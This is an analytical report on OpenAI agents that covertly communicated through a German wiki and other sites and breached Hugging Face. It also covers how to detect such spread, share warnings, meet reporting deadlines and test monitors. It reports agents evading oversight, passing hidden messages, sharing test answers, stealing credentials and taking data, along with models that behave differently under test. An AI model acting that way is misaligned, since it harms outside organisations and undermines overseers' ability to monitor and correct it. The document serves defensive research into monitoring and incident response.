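The researchers published their data, and volunteers used it to search other sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had an AI agent use the data to search for the odd names and phrases that the posters reused. The agent found new sites within hours. A group of volunteers called Swarmchasers soon counted at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

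Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared six independent investigations. Many matched strings of text or usernames from DseWiki with identical ones posted elsewhere at about the same time. Others looked for unusual questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. One investigator counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group counted 23, but everyone the reporters spoke to agreed there were more than ten.

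Public logs also helped with detection. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting one link tens of thousands of times. Anyone could read the agents' own database queries in those requests.

Some matches are much better evidence than others. A long random string that appears on two sites almost certainly has a common origin, whereas a question about Iowa's cancer rates could come from a student. Even a matching username does not prove that agents communicated, because agents running on the same model often choose the same name. For example, 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same name for their code branch. To show that something spread from one site to another, an investigator would need evidence that an agent read it on the first site before posting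 it on the second.

Searches like these also cannot show how many agents were affected. The posts carried about 3,700 names, but an agent may use several names, and one that reads a post and acts on it without replying leaves no text to find. DseWiki did not keep edits of 64 characters or fewer, so some evidence is permanently lost. Axios reports that most of the volunteers' finds were only a handful of posts, that many lacked independent confirmation, and that investigators had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

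It is possible to estimate how much a search has missed if two groups work independently. Suppose one finds 20 sites, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's sites, so it probably found about half of all the sites, which would make the total about 30:

estimated total = first group's finds × second group's finds / finds in common

Many of the volunteers started from the same phrases, so their searches were not independent. The searches would tend to find the same sites and miss the same ones, so this formula would give too low a total.

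Later work found more activity. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, identified 55 sites that OpenAI's agents had targeted. The company's study covered March to 20 September, starting two months before the first post on DseWiki. Most of the data the agents collected was public.

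OpenAI can instead search its own agents' records. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the company is working backwards month by month from the Hugging Face attack. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that it had informed more than 100 organisations by 1 October. Searching these records can find agents that only read, and it doesn't depend on a site keeping its old pages.

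### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence

In July, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but did not know who was behind it. The attackers' own records were at OpenAI, which did not know what the attackers had done. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi points out that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the authorities before OpenAI realised its part in it.

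Two matches connected the cases on 20 July. The agents' files contained Hugging Face's credentials, and Hugging Face's findings included the name of OpenAI's package server. Either match alone might have had another explanation, such as someone else using the same leaked credentials, but together they left little doubt. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration.

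The companies had already been in touch for three days, but OpenAI had asked only about its own data and had no reason yet to compare Hugging Face's evidence with its agents' files.

A standing exchange of indicators would make that comparison routine. An indicator is a distinctive detail, such as a server name or a stolen credential, that helps another organisation recognise the same event. If Hugging Face had submitted its indicators when it shut out the last agents on 13 July, and OpenAI's systems had automatically checked them against its own server names and its agents' files, OpenAI could have found the match a week earlier.

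That could have prevented much of what happened inside OpenAI afterwards, up to 19 July, but it would not have saved Hugging Face's data, which agents had started taking on 11 July. This is the best case, because Hugging Face may not have found the server name by 13 July.

A notice from OpenAI about DseWiki on 21 June would have come even earlier, more than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers believe that different groups of agents were involved in the two incidents, so the notice would probably not have included details that Hugging Face could match to activity on its own systems. But other sites and developers would have learned that agents restricted to reading were leaving messages for one another, and could have looked for the same behaviour.

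### Identifiers, databases and sharing bodies

Agents on DseWiki chose their own names. An operator could identify its agents more reliably by having its network gateway digitally sign every request they send, for example with HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard for signing web requests. A public registry would then match each signature to an operator and give a contact for complaints. On 2 June, DseWiki's moderator could have used such a registry to tell OpenAI about the posts, 19 days before the first visit from OpenAI's network.

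Such a scheme would cover only cooperative operators and traffic that goes through the gateway. Agents on the wiki also discussed using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A site could reject unsigned edits, but it would also reject edits from most human visitors unless it had another way to recognise them.

Incident databases collect cases after the fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, which covers DseWiki, draws on two news stories and OpenAI's response, so it could not have warned anyone in June. It is useful for linking related cases, such as the Vanderbilt activity, which it lists as a similar incident.

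Automated databases need checking before anyone uses them to measure how often such failures occur. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, an AI-generated entry, dates the start of the activity to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), a second entry for the same event, dates it to spring 2024. Using both entries would count one event twice and put it in the wrong years.

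Computer security has bodies that pass on warnings, such as national emergency response teams and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's disclosure policy allows it to tell these bodies about flaws it finds in other companies' software, but sets no strict deadlines for publication. Warnings about agents' behaviour fit less easily into this system. For example, OpenAI's policy for assigning identification numbers to vulnerabilities in its own products excludes model behaviour and directs people to separate safety channels.

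In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That could help one developer warn another, but the first person to notice the agents on DseWiki was the moderator of a small wiki. An exchange would need to accept reports from people like this moderator, who will never be members.

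### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' summary of both laws, *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in general and two days for the most severe cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

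The table shows how far an outbreak could grow in that time if the operator of the example fleet learns of it when 250 of the fleet's 10,000 agents are affected, and nobody contains it before the report is due.

| Deadline | Time allowed | Doublings, if the number doubles every 3 hours | Agents affected by then, if it doubles every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most severe incidents | 2 days | 16 | 390 |
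| New York | 72 hours | 24 | 490 |
| EU, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 40 | 750 |
| California, and EU in general | 15 days | 120 | 4,500 |

If the number of affected agents doubled every three hours, nearly every agent would be affected before even the shortest deadline. Individual hand-offs can be even faster. On 20 June, an agent on DseWiki claimed to have used another agent's tip 14 minutes after it appeared. A 72-hour deadline is about 300 times as long.

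Suppose ten operators each run a copy of the example fleet, and a failure spreads evenly among all their agents through a public site. Each operator audits 100 transcripts an hour, with a judge that catches half the cases after a three-hour delay. Working alone, each would raise the alarm when an average of 92 of its own agents were affected. Together they read ten times as many transcripts, so the first alarm would come when about nine agents per fleet were affected. If the operator that raised it told the others immediately, the group would gain an average of 3.3 doublings, or ten hours. Any delay in sharing the warning would reduce that gain.

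A warning that took longer than ten hours would typically arrive after the other operators' own alarms. If the outbreak doubled every three days, they would have ten days instead of ten hours, so a report after 72 hours could still be useful. A report after 15 days would be too late in both cases.

Reports under the EU code also go to authorities, not the public, so an authority would have to pass the warning on. The laws may not apply to these events at all. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not cover them. According to The Next Web, a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into the EU code's categories either. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report on DseWiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived.

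These deadlines are better suited to learning from incidents than to stopping them. If a 15-day deadline had started when addresses linked to OpenAI first visited DseWiki, the report would have been due on 6 July, two weeks after the editing stopped. A regulator with that report and one about the internal message board could have seen that agents on two different kinds of test had started sharing answers, and could have asked which other tests OpenAI should check.

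### The costs of sharing

Agents' records can contain customers' private data. In September, OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its agents had posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites through unlisted links. Sending raw transcripts to other companies could make such leaks worse. The DseWiki researchers tried to remove personal information from their data and left out nearly all human traffic. If each personal assistant had a fixed identifier, websites could use it to track its owner across the web. Identifying only the operator, with a temporary code that the operator can trace to a particular agent, would reduce that risk.

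The objection based on commercial secrecy is partly valid. The posts on DseWiki contained answers to test questions, and publishing them may make those tests useless and reveal to competitors what a developer is training its models to do. Sharing a message that spread a failure could also be unsafe, because other agents might read the copy and spread the failure further. But none of these risks prevents a company from telling a site owner that its agents have visited the site. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him by 9 September, 80 days after the first visit from its network.

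Fear of liability may be the greatest obstacle to early reporting. The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and that California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. A company that reports early may supply evidence against itself before it understands what happened. Seetharaman and Satter's sources described resistance within OpenAI, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation, though OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged one. Legislators could reduce this fear by passing a law that a prompt warning does not count as an admission of fault, while leaving companies liable for any harm they cause.

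Most of these objections are much weaker against a short warning than against a full report. Within hours, the company could send a first notice giving only the affected site or service, the time range, a few indicators and a contact. It could share a stolen credential as a hash, which other companies could compare with hashes of their own credentials without learning the stolen one. Hashing protects server names less well because they are easier to guess.

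Exchanges can also spread mistakes. Someone could submit a competitor's server name to get the competitor's agents blocked, and a shared cloud address could implicate thousands of innocent customers. An operator that finds a match should therefore check its own records before it blocks anyone. In July, that would have meant searching the agents' files for Hugging Face's credentials.

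## Testing whether the monitoring works

If an operator's alarms stay silent for six months, either no failure has spread or the monitoring has missed one that did. Buehler and colleagues argue that silence is credible reassurance only if the operator has shown that the system can detect outbreaks of the relevant kind and size. The operator therefore has to create test outbreaks and time each stage, from the first affected agent to the end of the spread.

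### What to measure

The table gives invented results for one test outbreak in the example fleet.

| Measure | Example result |
|---|---|
| Prevalence at detection | 1% of the fleet, or 100 agents |
| Time from seed to alarm | 20 hours |
| Time from alarm to containment | 5 hours |
| False alarms per day | 0.25 |
| Coverage | 95% of agents and six of eight known channels |

The outbreak would have reached about 310 agents by the time staff contained it, well under the limit of 1,000.

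Two alarms can rank differently on time to detection than on prevalence at detection. In *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*, CUSUM detected outbreaks slightly sooner on average than a method based on moving averages, but it needed 47% of an outbreak's cases, compared with 41% for the other method. An operator who must catch a failure before it reaches a certain number of agents should give prevalence more weight.

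Averaging detection time over only the outbreaks that the system detected makes the system look better than it is. Suppose the alarm sounds at hour 12 in 25 test outbreaks and never sounds in five others. The average time to alarm is 12 hours, which leaves out the five failures. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* avoids this by scoring the share of the outbreak that remains at detection, so a missed outbreak can score zero. With a 24-hour deadline in place of the outbreak's length, each detected outbreak in the example would score 50%, and the average over all 30 would be 42%.

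A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* tested nine versions of three types of algorithm on 64 simulated outbreaks. When the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of about 5%, one widely used algorithm detected 97% of the outbreaks and the best new one detected them all. At just under 1%, the widely used algorithm detected 27% and the new one 94%. At a 5% rate, a monitor that checks every hour would raise more than one false alarm a day. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* found no method good enough for a large surveillance system, because those that caught most outbreaks raised too many false alarms.

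A coverage figure needs to specify the activity it is measured against. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, and for all tool use by its newer model Astra. OpenAI could fully meet that requirement without monitoring weaker models. If a system catches 95% of the outbreaks on the channels it covers, but a fifth of all outbreaks stay on other channels, it catches only 76% overall.

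Measuring coverage can be hard even with inside access. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a three-week exercise meant mainly to estimate how much of OpenAI's agent activity its monitors covered and to test whether agents could disable or subvert them. The two investigators read internal code and interviewed about a dozen staff. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, put coverage first among six claims that outside evaluators should test, ahead of the monitors' detection ability.

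### How many runs are enough

If the system catches every one of n test outbreaks, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Test outbreaks, all caught in time | Miss rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss in 30 raises the limit from 10% to about 15%. "Caught in time" should mean the alarm came before the deadline, which is 250 agents in the example fleet.

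The runs also have to differ in the ways real outbreaks would. Thirty releases of the same message show how well the system catches that message, but it might miss a different one every time.

### Replays

In a replay, the operator runs old records through the monitor in their original order and with their original delays, so the monitor receives nothing earlier than it would have in live operation. The operator notes when the first alarm sounds and how many agents were already affected. The records should include all the ordinary traffic from the same period, because without it the operator cannot count false alarms.

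Replays need few resources and use real behaviour. However, the recorded events are already fixed, so a replay cannot show whether staff would have acted on an alarm. It may also overcount false alarms. *Automated, Laboratory-based System Using the Internet for Disease Outbreak Detection, the Netherlands* points out that an alarm in old data counts as false if nobody recorded an outbreak at the time, although many such alarms may have been right. Someone should therefore investigate a sample of the "false" alarms before the operator raises the threshold to remove them.

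Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of old records that missed an incident because it did not cover all the relevant transcripts. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth, and noticed the omission only while gathering transcripts for METR.

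It then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding all four incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding all four known cases is a useful check, but a search that misses half of all such cases could still find these four. The four were also alike, since they all came from tests built by one outside partner. The search was not timed, so it does not show how soon a live monitor would have detected the incidents.

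### OpenAI's claim about its current monitors

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack states that the company's current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, since the agents wrote openly and at length about what they were doing, but the report doesn't explain how OpenAI reached that conclusion or give a false-alarm rate.

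The replay that OpenAI does describe tested a different system, auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before an agent carries them out. OpenAI ran it on transcripts from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The company calls these experiments preliminary and does not say how many transcripts it used or how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged.

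Hindsight is a further problem. OpenAI says it used hindsight to make its reviews of past transcripts better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. It also revised and expanded its live monitoring afterwards, but does not say how much of what it had learned went into that work. If much of it did, catching this incident would be weak evidence that the live monitors could catch a new one.

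"More than a day" could also mean a late warning. Agents first took data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so a page at any time up to 04:38 on 10 July would fit the claim. By then the new message board was 36 hours old and at least 76 agents had posted on it. Agents had also been running code inside another company's customer workload for 20 hours. OpenAI does not say which event would have triggered the page. If the "initial relevant activity" was the first connection to the internet after the server was rebuilt, the warning could have come just over three days before the breach.

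A fair test would use an incident that wasn't used to improve the monitors. Any newly discovered incident would qualify if staff ran the existing monitors on it before changing anything. The test should include all the agent traffic from the weeks of the incident to show how often the monitors page staff, since a monitor that paged them every hour would also have caught the attack. OpenAI could then publish the time of the first page, what triggered it, how many agents were on the board, and how many other pages staff would have received that week. Ideally, somebody outside the company would choose the records and keep them until the test.

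The exercise Rein and Kaufman describe does not confirm or refute OpenAI's claim, because it examined the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and the claim is about a later version.

Good replay results might not carry over to newer models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own finding that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning. A monitor that did well on July's transcripts could therefore do worse at catching the same behaviour in Astra.

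### Simulated outbreaks

An operator can use simulation to produce the dozens of outbreaks missing from its own records. It builds a closed copy of part of the fleet, with the same models, instructions and pattern of contacts but no access to real accounts or outside networks. It then gives one agent a seed, such as a wrong price or a note recommending a shortcut, and runs its normal monitoring on what follows. Before starting, the operator should place a marker in the copy and check that the marker cannot reach the live fleet.

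The operator should vary the carrier, the wording, the speed and the agent where the failure starts between runs. Some runs should instead contain a common-cause failure, such as a faulty update, to test whether staff mistake it for contagion. Others should contain no failure.

Thirty day-long runs with 10,000 agents would cost as much as running the whole fleet for a month. A copy with 500 agents would cut that to the cost of running the fleet for a day and a half, but the audit rate has to be scaled down too. With a perfect judge, auditing 100 transcripts an hour would find an outbreak in the copy after about one agent was affected, compared with 23 in the full fleet. Auditing five an hour would sample the same share of transcripts as in the full fleet and give the right average of 23. The copy also can't reproduce a file that 1,000 agents read, so it may understate how suddenly an outbreak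 can grow.

Buehler and colleagues recommend adding simulated outbreaks to real historical data where possible. For agents, the operator could take a month of ordinary records, insert the transcripts from a simulated outbreak at a random starting time, and run the monitor on the mixture. Repeating this with different starting times takes little extra work and shows how the alarm performs during busy Mondays and software releases. However, 300 insertions of the same outbreak are not 300 independent tests, because they don't add new kinds of outbreak.

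### Live drills

A drill tests what a simulation leaves out, such as whether the alert reaches someone awake with authority to act. The operator releases a harmless marked text into the live fleet and tracks where it spreads. The text might ask agents to add a made-up reference code to their internal notes.

It would be unwise to have the text ask agents to pass it on, because the drill could then become a real outbreak. A safer design is for drill software to deliver the copies itself, to a number of agents that doubles every three hours. If the software stops, so do the deliveries. A drill could run like this:

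1. Write down the pass mark, the maximum number of agents and the conditions for stopping early.
2. Try the text in a closed copy to check that agents do nothing unexpected with it.
3. List the agents that may receive it, leaving out any that handle payments, customers or safety-critical work.
4. Start at a random time, including nights and weekends, without telling the responders.
5. Track every copy by searching for the code, using a tool separate from the monitoring under test.
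6. Record when the alarm sounds, when a person sees it, and when somebody blocks the text.
7. Remove the code from files and saved memories, and search again a few weeks later for copies that agents had stored.

The network gateway should block anything containing the code from leaving the company. Senior managers should know that drills take place, and a drill controller should be on hand to stop responders before they do something expensive, such as pausing the whole fleet. If a real alarm sounds, the drill should end at once. If drills happen too often, responders may start to assume that every alarm is a drill.

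Because the drill text is harmless, a monitor that looks for harm may rightly ignore it. Drills are therefore better for testing alarms that detect repeated content, and for measuring the time from alarm to containment. They are a poor way to estimate a detection rate. If the operator stops a drill at 50 agents and no alarm has sounded, nobody knows whether an alarm would have sounded before the text reached 250. Running 30 drills at one a week would also take seven months, and the fleet may be running on different models by then.

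### Why published scores may not carry over

Published detector scores come mostly from conditions much easier than those in a live fleet. Researchers tested the graph-based detectors described earlier on small groups of agents with planted attackers, and one detector did little better than guessing on an unfamiliar attack.

Scores for monitors that read single transcripts have a similar weakness, because developers usually have to construct the attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. This suggests that misses depend on the kind of attack. A contagion may consist of one kind copied many times, so a monitor that misses one copy could miss the others too. If misses were random, even a 23% miss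 rate would delay detection by only about an hour in the example fleet.

A high score can also cover only the first stage of a system. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag constructed attacks, but not how often those cases pass the later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flags 95% of affected transcripts, the filters keep 60% of those, and staff recognise 80% of what they see, the whole system catches about 46%.

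Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, as *OpenAI and Apollo Research tackle AI scheming with new evaluations* reports.

Testing monitors on real traffic avoids the problem of constructed attacks, but nobody knows how many failures that traffic contains. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how many cases its monitors missed in real traffic without more targeted tests. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests including recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors.

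An operator choosing a detector could first run it silently on its own traffic for a few weeks to count the false alarms, then add simulated outbreaks that the detector's developers have never seen. The operator should also log how it discovered every real failure that spread, including those it found late. If users reported six out of ten of these failures before any alarm sounded, that is better evidence of how well the monitoring works than a benchmark score.
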